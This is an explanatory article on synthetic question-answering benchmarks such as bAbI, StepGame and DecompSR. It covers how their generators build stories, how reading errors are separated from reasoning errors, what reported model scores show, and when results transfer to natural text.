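# Synthetic question-answering benchmarks for reasoning: what they can show and how far results transfer to natural language

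## How a synthetic question-answering benchmark is made

A synthetic question-answering benchmark is a test for language-processing systems in which a computer program generates all the texts, questions and answers. The program starts from a world state or a set of rules, describes it in simple sentences, and generates questions whose answers it can compute. No person writes the stories or marks the right answers, so researchers can generate a thousand items or a million, and can often make them longer or harder by changing a setting. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to examine one reasoning skill at a time, such as tracking an object as people carry it around, in language that is trivial to read.

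The best-known example is bAbI, a suite of twenty tasks from Facebook AI Research. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, designed it because existing tests made it hard to tell which ability a system lacked when it got a question wrong. A single question in MCTest, a set of 660 stories with questions, could require several abilities, such as working out whom a pronoun meant, drawing a deduction and supplying common sense. Weston and colleagues borrowed an approach from software testing, where programmers check each part of a program with the smallest test that will do. They designed each bAbI task to test one skill, as independently of the others as possible, and regarded the whole set as prerequisites for any system that could hold a conversation. They chose question answering because it is easy to grade: every answer is a single word or a short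 list of words, and is either right or wrong.

### The generator

The bAbI generator resembles an old text adventure game, in which characters move between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Its entities are persons, objects and locations, and each has a state. A person's state includes their location, any objects they are holding and sometimes a condition such as hunger. An object's state may include its size, its colour and whether it is edible. A location's state includes its neighbouring locations and the direction of each.

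The people in this world, or actors, can go to a location, get an object, drop it, put it in or on something, or give it to someone else. To keep the world coherent, an actor cannot get an object that someone already holds, drop one they do not have, or go to a place that is not connected to where they are. Each task uses only the actions it needs. Task 1, which asks where a person is, needs only *go*, while task 2, which asks where an object is, needs *go*, *get* and *drop*.

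A run of the simulation is a sequence of valid actions. At each step, the program either follows a rule for the actor (hungry people may look for food) or picks a valid action at random, then updates the states. It records the run as a list of commands such as *joe go playground*. A simple grammar then turns the commands into English sentences and varies the words, so that *get* becomes "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and *drop* becomes "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". In some tasks, a pronoun replaces a name, or one sentence covers two people.

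The public code for the generator is a rewrite that cannot reproduce the published dataset item for item, though its developers found that it gives very similar scores. According to its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, the program stores every fact as a clause such as (true, john, teleport, kitchen), which means that John moved to the kitchen. Replacing "true" with "false" would negate the clause. Even static facts must be written as actions, so when a story opens with John already in the garden, the program records that an entity named "god" put him there. To print a story, the program takes the next clause, finds all the sentence patterns that fit it, and picks one at random. Users can also choose to output strings of symbols instead of English, or increase the number of inference steps in the tasks on size and route finding.

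### One question from command to answer

Weston and colleagues illustrate task 2 with the commands *joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football*. The last command is valid only if the football is lying in the playground when Joe arrives. The table shows the run line by line, with one possible wording for each line.

| Command | Sentence | World state afterwards | What a reader can infer about the football |
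|---|---|---|---|
| joe go playground | Joe went to the playground. | Joe and the football are in the playground | Nothing |
| bob go office | Bob travelled to the office. | Bob is in the office; the rest is unchanged | Nothing |
| joe get football | Joe picked up the football. | Joe holds the football, in the playground | It is in the playground |

The program now generates the question "Where is the football?" and looks up the answer, "playground", in the world state. No sentence states the football's location, so a reader has to infer it from the last sentence, which links the football to Joe, and the first, which links Joe to the playground.

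This example illustrates four terms common in work on such benchmarks. "Joe picked up the football" comes from a *template*, a sentence pattern with slots, here "X picked up the Y". The sentences about Joe are *supporting facts* because the answer depends on both. The sentence about Bob is a *distractor*, a statement that is true in the generated world but not needed to answer the question. A *hop* is one step of combining stated facts, and answering a k-hop question requires a chain of k stated relations. The football question is a two-hop question because its answer links the football to Joe and Joe to the playground.

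Whether a sentence is a supporting fact or a distractor depends on the question and on later events in the story. If the question is "Where is Bob?", the sentence about Bob is the only supporting fact and the other two are distractors. If the story continues with "Joe went to the garden", Joe still has the football, so the answer to the question about the football changes to "garden", and the sentence about the playground changes from a supporting fact to a distractor.

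The public generator identifies supporting facts automatically by keeping, alongside the world state, a second record of what a reader could know so far. When Joe picks up the football, the program adds the football's location to this record. It also stores which lines gave it each piece of information, so it can supply the supporting line numbers with the answer. In the example, the world state contains the football's location from the beginning, but a reader cannot work it out until the last line.

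Stories in the dataset are usually longer than this. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 15.5 sentences for task 2, which has two supporting facts, and 51.9 for task 3, which has three. It describes each item as a triple (p, q, a) of passage, question and answer, together with a set of supporting facts. The generator draws events from a set E, ways of wording them from a set L and questions from a set Q. Together these form the task's *concept set*, C = E ∪ L ∪ Q. Task 1 has a very small concept set, in which people move, each move is described in one sentence, and the question is where a person is. Task 11 adds only pronouns to L, but a reader must now combine the sentence containing "he" with the one that names him, so the number of supporting facts rises from one to two.

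### The twenty tasks and the scores of 2015

The twenty tasks cover reasoning from one, two or three supporting facts, the difference between giver and receiver, yes/no questions, counting and lists, negation and uncertainty, pronouns and conjunctions, and the order of events. The rest cover simple deduction and induction, relative position and size, routes between rooms, and motives for actions.

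The tasks use a vocabulary of only about 150 words, and each typically has four actors, six locations and three objects. Weston and colleagues gave each method 1,000 training questions per task and tested it on another 1,000. A method passed a task if it reached 95% accuracy. They call both this threshold and the number of training examples arbitrary.

Their comparison ran from very simple methods to fairly elaborate ones. The N-gram baseline is a linear classifier that predicts the answer from short runs of words in the story. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a neural network that reads the story in order and carries a compressed trace of it forward to the question. A memory network instead stores every sentence separately and learns a function s that scores how well a stored sentence matches the question. With x for the question and m₁, m₂ and so on for the sentences, it retrieves

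o₁ = argmaxᵢ s(x, mᵢ), and then o₂ = argmaxᵢ s([x, o₁], mᵢ).

It picks the sentence that best matches the question, then the sentence that best matches the question and the first sentence together. This is close to the path through the football story, where "football" leads to a sentence about Joe and "Joe" leads to the playground. The original memory network always made two retrievals. The best version in the comparison determined when to stop retrieving, partly accounted for word order, and used a nonlinear scoring function.

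| Accuracy in 2015 (%) | N-gram baseline | LSTM | Best memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 36 | 50 | 100 |
| Two supporting facts | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 100 |
| Counting | 52 | 49 | 85 |
| Positional reasoning | 46 | 51 | 65 |
| Path finding | 0 | 8 | 36 |
| Mean of all twenty tasks | 34 | 49 | 93 |

The LSTM's 20% on two supporting facts is barely better than guessing among six locations. It passed none of the twenty tasks, though its 94% on one of the pronoun tasks was only one point short. The best memory network passed sixteen, but its training data marked the supporting facts for each question, while the N-gram baseline and the LSTM were trained only on questions and answers. Part of the gap between the LSTM's 49% and the memory network's 93% therefore comes from richer training data.

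More training examples fixed some of the failures. The memory network needed 5,000 training questions to pass the task on lists and 10,000 to pass the one on counting. It still failed positional reasoning and path finding with 10,000, and Weston and colleagues suspected that both require a general search procedure, which none of their methods had. The 65% on positional reasoning is also only modestly above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because the questions are yes-or-no.

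In 2021, Tamari and colleagues reported accuracy above 99% on the original bAbI tasks, both for architectures built specially for bAbI and for general language models fine-tuned on it.

### From learning methods to finished models

Each of the 2015 scores describes a *learning method*, a procedure that researchers train afresh on each benchmark. Weston and colleagues noted that someone could write a program by hand to solve the tasks, but that program would not be learning to solve them. They also released the tasks in Hindi and in a version with shuffled English words that no person could read, and expected a good learning method to do about equally well on all versions.

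Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) point out in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* that most bAbI tasks leave the necessary rules unstated. Even in task 1, the stories don't include the rule that someone who moves to a place is then at that place, so a method that starts with no prior knowledge has to learn it from the training examples.

Today researchers mostly give such tasks to a *finished model*, a set of trained weights that they test without training it further. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, formally distinguish a "modeling approach" from a "system". A modeling approach, which corresponds to a learning method, is a function that takes a training set and returns a system. A system, which corresponds to a finished model, is a function from inputs to outputs with its parameters already fixed. A large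 language model's training data already includes many sentences about people going into kitchens, so the model does not have to learn what going somewhere means from bAbI stories.

The same questions can thus yield scores that measure different things. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) reports both kinds in one table. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was given only a few worked examples in its prompt and scored 98.4% on task 1 and 60.8% on task 2. A 1.4-billion-parameter version of Mamba, trained on the tasks themselves, scored 100% and 95%. Mamba's scores show that its architecture can learn this kind of story from examples, whereas GPT-3's show how well it did with only its earlier training and a short prompt. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that the smaller model reasons better in general.

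A model can also lose marks because it doesn't know the benchmark's answer conventions. If John is either in the classroom or in the playground, and the question is whether he is in the classroom, task 10 expects the answer "maybe". Training on the task provides many examples of this convention, but a model tested without that training has to infer it from the prompt, and a sensible answer in other words may be marked wrong.

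When the model under test is already trained, the stories can be put to new uses. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scattered bAbI sentences through the text of long books and asked over thirty language models the original questions to see how much of a long input the models could use. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026), which derives from task 2, used templates to write more natural stories about people who pick up, carry and put down objects, and gave them to human readers as well as models.

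Generators are now also used to produce training material. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than a hundred of them, each with a program that checks answers, for both testing models and training them by trial and reward. According to *Frontier Learning* (2026), developers increasingly include such problems in post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

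### Later families

Later benchmarks keep the basic recipe, a formal world first and sentences afterwards, and put other worlds into it.

- **Kinship stories:** Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, generate a family tree, choose a relation to ask about, and work backwards to k facts that imply it, which they put into words with the help of paraphrases by crowdworkers.
- **Rule sets:** Clark and colleagues generate facts and if-then rules in logic, derive everything that follows, and ask whether a given statement is true.
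- **Grid positions:** Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, link k + 1 entities by k relations such as "left" or "top-right" and ask how two of the entities lie relative to each other.
- **Logic puzzles:** Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, fill in a grid of houses and occupants, list the true clues about it, and delete clues for as long as the remaining ones still allow only one solution.

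The order of steps varies between benchmarks. bAbI simulates events in its world and then generates questions about the outcome. Sinha and colleagues choose the answer before the facts, which lets them fix in advance how many facts a solver must combine.

### Three questions about transfer

For any of these benchmarks, a result on generated sentences may not carry over to language that people write. Researchers use the term "transfer" for three separate questions about this, each of which needs a different experiment.

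A *matched rewording* tests whether a model still succeeds when the same problem comes in natural wording. It keeps the logical problem fixed and changes only how the text expresses it, so any change in the score must come from the language. However, it is easy to alter the problem along with the words. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. One part of the puzzle generator handles the logic and another the English. Giving the characters unusual names leaves the puzzle unchanged, but replacing a character's statement changes the solution, so a drop in accuracy after that replacement would not be evidence about wording.

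Liu and colleagues call the degree to which two benchmarks, such as a synthetic and a natural one, rank methods alike their *concurrence*. Each learning method gets a score P₁ when trained and tested on benchmark B₁, and a score P₂ when trained afresh and tested on benchmark B₂. Concurrence is the correlation between P₁ and P₂ across the methods. One measure they use is Kendall's τ, which compares the methods two at a time and equals 1 when both benchmarks put every pair in the same order. They treat values above 0.8 as high. Concurrence can be perfect even when the scores differ widely, for example if every method scores thirty points lower on natural text but their order stays the same.

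*Training transfer* is an improvement on natural-language tasks caused by training on synthetic problems. To establish it, an experimenter has to compare a model trained on the synthetic problems with an otherwise similar model that was not, testing both on text that people wrote. A high score after training is not enough, since the model might have scored as well without the synthetic problems.

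Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model that already solves kinship puzzles in any wording may gain nothing from further training on them. Even among human-written benchmarks, similar rankings of learning methods do not guarantee that a model trained on one benchmark will do well on another. Liu and colleagues found that SQuAD, a large collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, ranks learning methods much as other human-written benchmarks do, but models trained only on SQuAD perform poorly on other benchmarks.

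## Isolating a reasoning skill by making the language easy to read

A wrong answer to a question about ordinary prose is hard to diagnose because different failures can produce the same answer. Suppose a letter contains the sentence "Maria left the keys with her brother, who lives in Leeds", and a system names the wrong city when asked where the keys are. It may have misread "left the keys with" and concluded that Maria took them along. It may have read the sentence correctly but stored it badly, losing the link between the keys and the brother. Or it may have had both facts available and failed to combine them.

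In bAbI's first year, researchers could not easily tell why a system got a question wrong, even though the sentences were easy. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) pointed out that every earlier system for bAbI learned end to end, from raw text straight to the answer. A mistake could therefore come from poor understanding of the sentences, poor encoding of the facts or too little capacity in the model, and researchers could not read the network's internal vectors to find out which. Lee and colleagues credit this criticism to a 2015 blog post by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux, *Deconstructing AI-complete question-answering: going beyond toy tasks*. Dupoux (2016) later argued, in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, that computer models of how infants learn language should also move from toy problems to the full complexity of the learning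 situation. Lee and colleagues instead kept the toy problems and separated the stages of the system.

### How small reading errors add up

An idealised formula shows why the stages are hard to tell apart from a score. Let p be the chance that a system reads and stores one sentence correctly, k the number of sentences it needs, and r the chance that it reasons correctly once it has read them all correctly. Then

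accuracy = pᵏ × r.

The formula assumes that misreading one sentence doesn't change the chance of misreading the next, that a single misreading always makes the answer wrong, and that lucky guesses never happen.

If answering a question requires understanding ten sentences, a system that reads each one correctly 95% of the time and reasons perfectly scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A system that reads perfectly but reasons correctly only 60% of the time gets about the same score. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether a system needs better language processing or better reasoning.

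Testing at several depths does not help much on its own. If each step of combining two facts succeeds with chance q, a chain of k facts needs k − 1 such steps, so r = qᵏ⁻¹. Accuracy then falls with depth in nearly the same way whether p or q is low.

Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem by raising p towards 1, so that accuracy comes close to r. Longer chains need p to be closer to 1. With p = 0.99, reading errors alone reduce accuracy to 90% at ten sentences and 37% at a hundred. With p = 0.999, accuracy is still 90% at a hundred sentences.

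The value of p depends on the reader as well as the text. A model that is already trained can interpret "journeyed", but a network trained from scratch has to learn the word from the same thousand questions that are supposed to teach it to reason. For the learning methods of 2015, simple text therefore made it easier to tell whether a wrong answer came from poor reasoning, but it did not rule out a failure to learn the language.

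### Separating the stages on bAbI

Lee and colleagues divided the problem into semantic parsing (turning each sentence into a formal statement), knowledge encoding, and inference. For the parsing, they used standard software for analysing grammar and recognising names. This simple parser was 100% accurate because bAbI has a small vocabulary and no ambiguous grammar. The later steps used only the parser's output, not the original text.

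Their encoding treats most bAbI facts as a statement that one thing belongs to another. If Mary is in the garden, Mary belongs to the garden, and if she holds the football, the football belongs to her. Each person, object and place gets a vector of length 1, and the program stores a fact as the *outer product* of two vectors, which is a matrix. With f for the football, m for Mary and g for the garden, two sentences become

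- "Mary got the football": f mᵀ
- "Mary travelled to the garden": m gᵀ

To find out where the football is, the program can multiply the two matrices:

(f mᵀ)(m gᵀ) = f (mᵀm) gᵀ = f gᵀ.

The middle term disappears because m has length 1, so mᵀm = 1. This leaves the encoding of "the football belongs to the garden", which no sentence stated.

For example, let f = (1, 0, 0), m = (0, 1, 0) and g = (0, 0, 1). Then f mᵀ is a three-by-three matrix of zeros except for a 1 in the football's row and Mary's column, and m gᵀ has its 1 in Mary's row and the garden's column. Their product has a 1 in the football's row and the garden's column. If Mary had picked up the football and John had gone to the garden, the product would be all zeros, because the dot product of Mary's and John's vectors is zero.

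Because facts change over time, the program also needs a rule to use the latest ones. In Lee and colleagues' story, Mary goes to the kitchen, gets the football there and travels to the garden. The program first finds the football's latest owner, Mary, and then her latest location, the garden. When Mary drops the football, the program performs the multiplication above and stores the result, f gᵀ, as a new fact. Mary then returns to the kitchen, but the football stays in the garden.

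Path finding and positional reasoning needed different mathematics. In path finding, directions accumulate. If the garden is south of the office and the office is south of the bedroom, the way from the garden to the bedroom is "north, north". Lee and colleagues represent each direction by a matrix that acts on the vector of a place, with north as the inverse of south, so that two steps south and two steps north cancel out. In positional reasoning, if one object is below a second and the second is below a third, the first is simply "below" the third, so they chose matrices that do not change when multiplied by themselves.

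The program scored 100% on eighteen of the twenty tasks, 99.8% on the task about givers and receivers and 99.5% on the one about induction. Lee and colleagues traced the remaining errors to the data. Some of the dataset's answers about givers ignored the latest handover. In one induction story, two lions are green and a third is yellow, so the colour of a fourth is unclear.

These scores show that the tasks' sentences contain enough information to answer the questions, and that short, fixed calculations are enough to extract the answers. They also show that many of the twenty tasks are less distinct than their names suggest, since finding an object, comparing sizes and deducing what a mouse fears all use the same multiplication. Only path finding and positional reasoning need several relations at once, and the best memory network of 2015 did worst on those two tasks. Lee and colleagues concluded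 that judging a network's capacity by bAbI alone could be dangerous.

People wrote the program's rules for ownership, dropping things and opposite directions, and the program adjusted nothing in response to right or wrong answers. Its scores therefore show nothing about learning, including whether any network could discover such rules from examples. Because the program did not learn from the training questions, Lee and colleagues could also test it on them, and it scored almost exactly the same.

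### A language model that reads and a logic program that reasons

Lee and colleagues could use a simple parser because bAbI has few kinds of sentence. StepGame, the benchmark of grid positions, has many more. Shi and colleagues designed it partly because bAbI's two spatial tasks use fixed wording and need only one or two sentences. They showed crowdworkers pictures of two entities and asked them to describe where one lay relative to the other. In each round, they showed the workers the good descriptions from earlier rounds and asked for different ones, stopping when no new ones came in. This produced 23 to 27 templates for each kind of relation, including some that use clock positions or compass points.

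To build a story, the generator picks k + 1 letters as entities and links them in a chain of k randomly chosen relations. It then chooses two of the entities for the question, puts each relation into words with a random template, and shuffles the sentences. Because the relations are random, a chain can double back and put the two chosen entities in the same spot, in which case the answer is "overlap". In a noisier version, the generator adds distractors, which can be side branches, separate chains, or extra links that offer another route to the same answer.

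Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, used GPT-3 to translate such stories into logical facts and a logic solver to do the reasoning. GPT-3's prompt included a few example sentences with their translations, such as "Max journeyed to the bathroom" with go(Max, bathroom). The solver combined the translated facts with handwritten rules. For StepGame, the main rule gives each relation an offset on a grid, such as (−1, 0) for "left". The solver places one of the two entities in the question at (0, 0) and adds up the offsets along the chain to find the other's position, so an entity at (−3, 0) is to the left.

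On bAbI, GPT-3 alone averaged 80.3% with worked examples in its prompt and 86.2% when the examples also spelled out the reasoning. With the solver, it averaged 99.99%. The gap was widest in path finding, where GPT-3 scored 21% alone and 100% with the solver. On five-hop StepGame stories with distractors, it scored 32% alone and 92.9% with the solver, and nearly all the remaining disagreements came from faulty labels in the dataset.

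The sentences were the same in both conditions, so GPT-3 could clearly read them, and faulty reasoning is the most likely cause of most of its errors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because translating a sentence on request is easier than reading a whole story while working out an answer, and GPT-3 may have read less accurately in the second case. The solver also used rules about the world that GPT-3 had to supply itself when it worked without the solver.

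The same solver scores much lower when paired with a weaker reader. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) removed or repaired StepGame's wrong templates, then asked three OpenAI models to extract the relation from each of 200 sentences. Davinci, a large version of GPT-3, made 2 mistakes, GPT-3.5 Turbo made 8, and the small Curie made 119. Paired with the solver, Davinci got 2 of 1,000 questions wrong, both because of a sentence that placed one entity between 2 and 3 on a clock face centred on another. Curie with the same solver scored 46% on one-hop stories. Since the solver makes no mistakes, all of Curie's wrong answers come from misreading the sentences.

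The formula does not fit Curie's results. If the model had read each sentence correctly 46% of the time, independently of the others, it would have scored well under 1% at ten hops, but it scored 61%. Its errors must have become rarer in the longer stories or partly cancelled out.

Li and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that matches each sentence against the list of templates. Combined with the solver, this program scored 100% at every depth, so a perfect score is possible without any learning, as it is on bAbI.

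They mainly wanted to know what limited GPT-4 when it had to do the reasoning itself. Asked for an answer directly, it got 100% of one-hop questions right and 25% of ten-hop questions. They then had it repeat three steps: find the next sentence that mentions the current entity, restate the relation in simple words, and calculate the new coordinates. This raised its ten-hop score to 65%. When they added a search procedure that built the whole chain of entities beforehand, trying several continuations and dropping dead ends, GPT-4 scored 95%.

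Li and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could handle the relations and the coordinates but struggled to sort shuffled sentences into a chain. Their results support this, but they tested GPT-4 on only 20 questions per depth, so 95% means 19 right answers and 65% means 13. Building the chain first clearly helped only at nine and ten hops, and made no consistent difference between four and eight. A ready-made chain was also not enough for weaker models. Given chains that GPT-4 had built, Davinci scored 50% at ten hops and Turbo 35%.

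If the conclusion holds, easy language alone does not isolate *spatial* reasoning. The r in the formula covers at least two skills, putting facts in a usable order and combining them, and only the second involves space.

### Changing one property at a time

Researchers can test such explanations directly by using a generator to change only the order of the sentences. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a successor to StepGame built for this purpose, has more than five million items. It varies five properties independently: the number of hops, the wording of the relations, the names of the entities, the presence of distractors and the order of the sentences. Its chains come from a walk on a grid that never visits the same point twice, so a question labelled as ten hops needs all ten. A solver with a hand-written translator for the templates answers every question correctly, which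 confirms that the answers follow from the stories.

The basic test used shuffled English stories without distractors, and the entities had names such as XJX. Each model received five worked examples and then answered 200 questions at each depth.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 hop | 2 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops | 100 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 60 | 29 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
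| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98 | 77 | 37 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| o1 | 98 | 65 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99 | 67 | 62 | 34 | 14 | 14 |
| o4-mini | 99 | 83 | 65 | 52 | 36 | 7 |

With eight possible answers, guessing gives about 12% accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed better than the models in the table, but their accuracy dropped markedly at 50 hops and approached the guessing rate at 100. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would perform.

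Some of the scores reflect more than reasoning ability. OpenAI's o1 scored below the guessing rate because it often replied that the story contained too little information, which counts as a wrong answer. It gave this reply less often when the prompt had no worked examples, and its five-hop score was 47% instead of 21%.

The one-hop column is close to a pure reading test, since each question requires reading one sentence and at most reversing a direction. Most models score 97% or more there. When they fail, they tend to fail on the same questions, which suggests a problem with the wording. For example, GPT-4o and o4-mini both took "the front right corner" to mean the lower right, but the generator uses it for the upper right. At greater depths this agreement disappears, and two models that miss the same question usually give different wrong answers, which looks more like guessing.

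McPheat and colleagues also measured reading separately by having models translate whole stories into logic for the solver. With a perfect solver, r = 1 and the formula reduces to pᵏ, so we can check whether a single value of p fits all depths. The table compares their results with pᵏ, using p = 0.993 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and p = 0.99 for GPT-4o.

| Hops | Gemini 2.5 Flash with solver | 0.993ᵏ | GPT-4o with solver | 0.99ᵏ |
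|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

The fit for Gemini is as good as the rounded results allow, while the fit for GPT-4o is good in the middle and poor at both ends. The values of p are rough because half of the stories contained distractors that the models also had to translate.

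At ten hops, GPT-4o scored 90% with the solver and 21% without it, so misreading can explain only a small part of its failure at that depth. At a hundred hops, even its translations were usually wrong. A long enough text can be hard to read without error even when each sentence is easy.

A low translation score can reflect trouble with writing valid logic code, even when the model understands the sentences. Kimi K2 answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly by itself, so it understood most of the sentences, but it got only about 40% right when it translated the story into logic code for a solver. Some models left out the punctuation mark that ends a logical statement, and the solver then rejected the whole story.

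The next table shows the scores when McPheat and colleagues changed the sentence order or added distractors to ordered stories. The scores for shuffled stories differ from the earlier ones because the worked examples in the prompt were different from those in the basic test.

| Accuracy (%) | 2 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops | 50 hops | 100 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in order | 57 | 24 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
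| GPT-4o, shuffled | 55 | 20 | 14 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, in order with distractors | 47 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| o4-mini, in order | 89 | 80 | 77 | 69 | 39 |
| o4-mini, shuffled | 86 | 65 | 48 | 16 | 7 |
| o4-mini, in order with distractors | 87 | 73 | 61 | 39 | 20 |

The o4-mini results support the idea that ordering is the bottleneck. The model solved 69% of fifty-hop stories when the sentences came in order and 16% when they did not. GPT-4o did badly either way. A likely reason is that it generated only about six tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, whereas o4-mini generated more than two thousand at ten hops. A model that writes out no intermediate steps has to combine all the relations internally, so a helpful order does little for it. Li and colleagues' diagnosis of GPT-4 therefore applies to a model that works step by step, but may not apply to the same model when it answers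 directly.

GPT-4o and o4-mini did about equally well whether the names were codes, first names, British cities or invented words. Changing the language had a larger effect in some cases. In Hindi, o4-mini scored 95% at one hop and 48% at ten, close to its English results, but in Swedish it scored only 30% at one hop and 7% at ten. One-hop questions require so little reasoning that the low one-hop score in Swedish must come mainly from the language or the form of the answer. Without that score, the ten-hop result could be mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

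Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tried to separate skills inside the model instead of in the text. They gave written problems to open models trained on both images and text. In each model, they found a direction in the internal vectors that distinguishes text from images, and removed it while the model worked. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on a task about following directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions by 5.6. The two tasks evidently depend on different internal resources. But because logical expressions contain hardly any English, we cannot tell from these two tasks whether the removal damaged reasoning about space or the reading of spatial words.

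### Removing outside knowledge

Easy sentences create a problem when a model already knows a lot about the world. If a story states that whales are mammals and mammals are animals, a model can answer that whales are animals without reading the story, so a correct answer is not evidence of deduction.

One way to keep a model from answering from memory is to make the story contradict common knowledge. In bAbI's deduction task, mice may be afraid of cats, but cats are afraid of sheep and wolves are afraid of mice. A model that relies on memory gets most of these questions wrong. The drawback is that a model that reasons well about neutral material may also answer wrongly, because the story conflicts with what it learned earlier.

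Fictional categories avoid the conflict. If every dax is a blicket and every blicket is a wug, then every dax is a wug, and no training text about daxes can help or mislead the model. The words "every" and "is a" keep their usual meaning, so the sentences remain easy to read. DecompSR uses invented names for entities in the same way. These names hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the models weren't relying on anything they had learned about the usual names.

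Replacing the words that carry the logic is much more drastic. In bAbI's version with a shuffled vocabulary, even the words for "went" and "where" change, so prior knowledge of English is useless. This is a fair test for a learning method, which can learn the new words from a thousand training examples. A model that is already trained has only the examples in its prompt, so it has to work out the new words before it can reason.

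McPheat and colleagues ran such a test with invented words for directions. Their prompt contained five stories in the invented wording, each followed by the same story in English. o4-mini's accuracy fell from 99% to 51% at one hop and from 52% to 26% at ten hops. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 37% at one hop and to the guessing rate at two hops.

McPheat and colleagues interpret this as a failure to apply known rules to new elements. However, much of the loss already appears at one hop, where there is nothing to combine. The prompt also made the task harder by using two invented words for each basic direction, so that both *voure* and *writent* meant "right". One example was inconsistent with this, equating being "at XAE's voure" with the six o'clock position, which is below. In the formula, the invented words lowered p, which easy language is meant to keep near 1.

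### Generated text that is hard to read

One way to measure how easy synthetic text is to read is to pair a parser with a solver and count the parser's errors. In the first thousand StepGame questions that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, only one error came from the parser, GPT-3. They also tested CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories whose sentences come from narratives written by crowdworkers, and GPT-3 misread something in 21 of 400 stories. In one story, two children asked their mother for permission to swim, and GPT-3 took one child to be the other's mother. It made no mistakes on a simpler version of the benchmark.

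Text can also become hard to read without becoming more natural. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) criticize SpartQA and SpaRTUN, two synthetic benchmarks about objects arranged in boxes, for this. Both cover more kinds of relation than StepGame, including containment, contact and distance, and researchers also use SpaRTUN as training data.

Part of the criticism concerns order, because the generators pick facts about a scene at random and describe them one after another. A person would probably describe how the boxes are arranged, then what each contains, and then compare the objects. A SpaRTUN story that Li and colleagues reproduce introduces objects one at a time and places some of them in a box before explaining how the two boxes are related.

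Li and colleagues also object to how SpaRTUN identifies objects by size, colour, type and number, as in "South of medium orange apple number one is medium orange apple number two." With letters for the apples, this would be "South of A is B". The spatial relation is the same, but the longer version makes the reader keep track of which apple is which, and the same story also contains two medium yellow apples in different boxes. Li and colleagues argue that this shifts the work from spatial reasoning to deciphering descriptions, for people as well as models.

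They support the argument with examples but do not count reading errors, so it is unclear how many wrong answers on these benchmarks come from the descriptions. The effect of names is easier to test than the effect of order. A generator could produce each story twice, once with full descriptions and once with letters, and any difference in accuracy would be due to the names. Order is less clear-cut because arranging facts is part of what StepGame tests, and a benchmark's designers have to decide whether to measure that skill or remove the need for it.

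Li and colleagues' own benchmark takes its scenes from simulated rooms. A typical story describes the shape of a kitchen and the rough position of each piece of furniture, then says where the pieces are relative to one another. GPT-4 did best of the models they tested, but all of them had more difficulty as the number of hops increased.

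## When a high score does not show the skill

A high score on a synthetic benchmark invites a simple inference: the questions require tracking objects, the model answers 98% of them correctly, so the model can track objects. This inference rests on assumptions that the score does not test. Let y(x) be the answer that the generator attaches to an item x, and f(x) the model's answer. The score estimates

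accuracy = P(f(x) = y(x)), for items x from the generator's distribution D.

A value near 1 means that the model usually gives the expected answer to the kind of item common in D. To conclude that the model has the skill, we must assume that no easier procedure gives the same answers on D, that y(x) is the right answer, and that the model is not recalling items from its training. The test problems must also differ in structure from the training problems, because otherwise a procedure that works only for those structures would score just as well. Researchers have found each of these assumptions to be false for some well-known synthetic benchmark.

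### Shortcuts in bAbI

Even the easiest bAbI task allows a procedure much simpler than tracking people. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* reproduces a ten-sentence story from the task with five questions in between. A program could answer them by finding the last sentence that contains the name in the question and copying its final word.

| Question | Last sentence with that name | Final word | Expected answer |
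|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Mary? | Mary moved to the bathroom. | bathroom | bathroom |
| Where is Daniel? | Daniel went back to the hallway. | hallway | hallway |
| Where is Daniel? (two sentences later) | Daniel went back to the hallway. | hallway | hallway |
| Where is Daniel? (after he moves) | Daniel travelled to the office. | office | office |
| Where is Sandra? | Sandra journeyed to the bathroom. | bathroom | bathroom |

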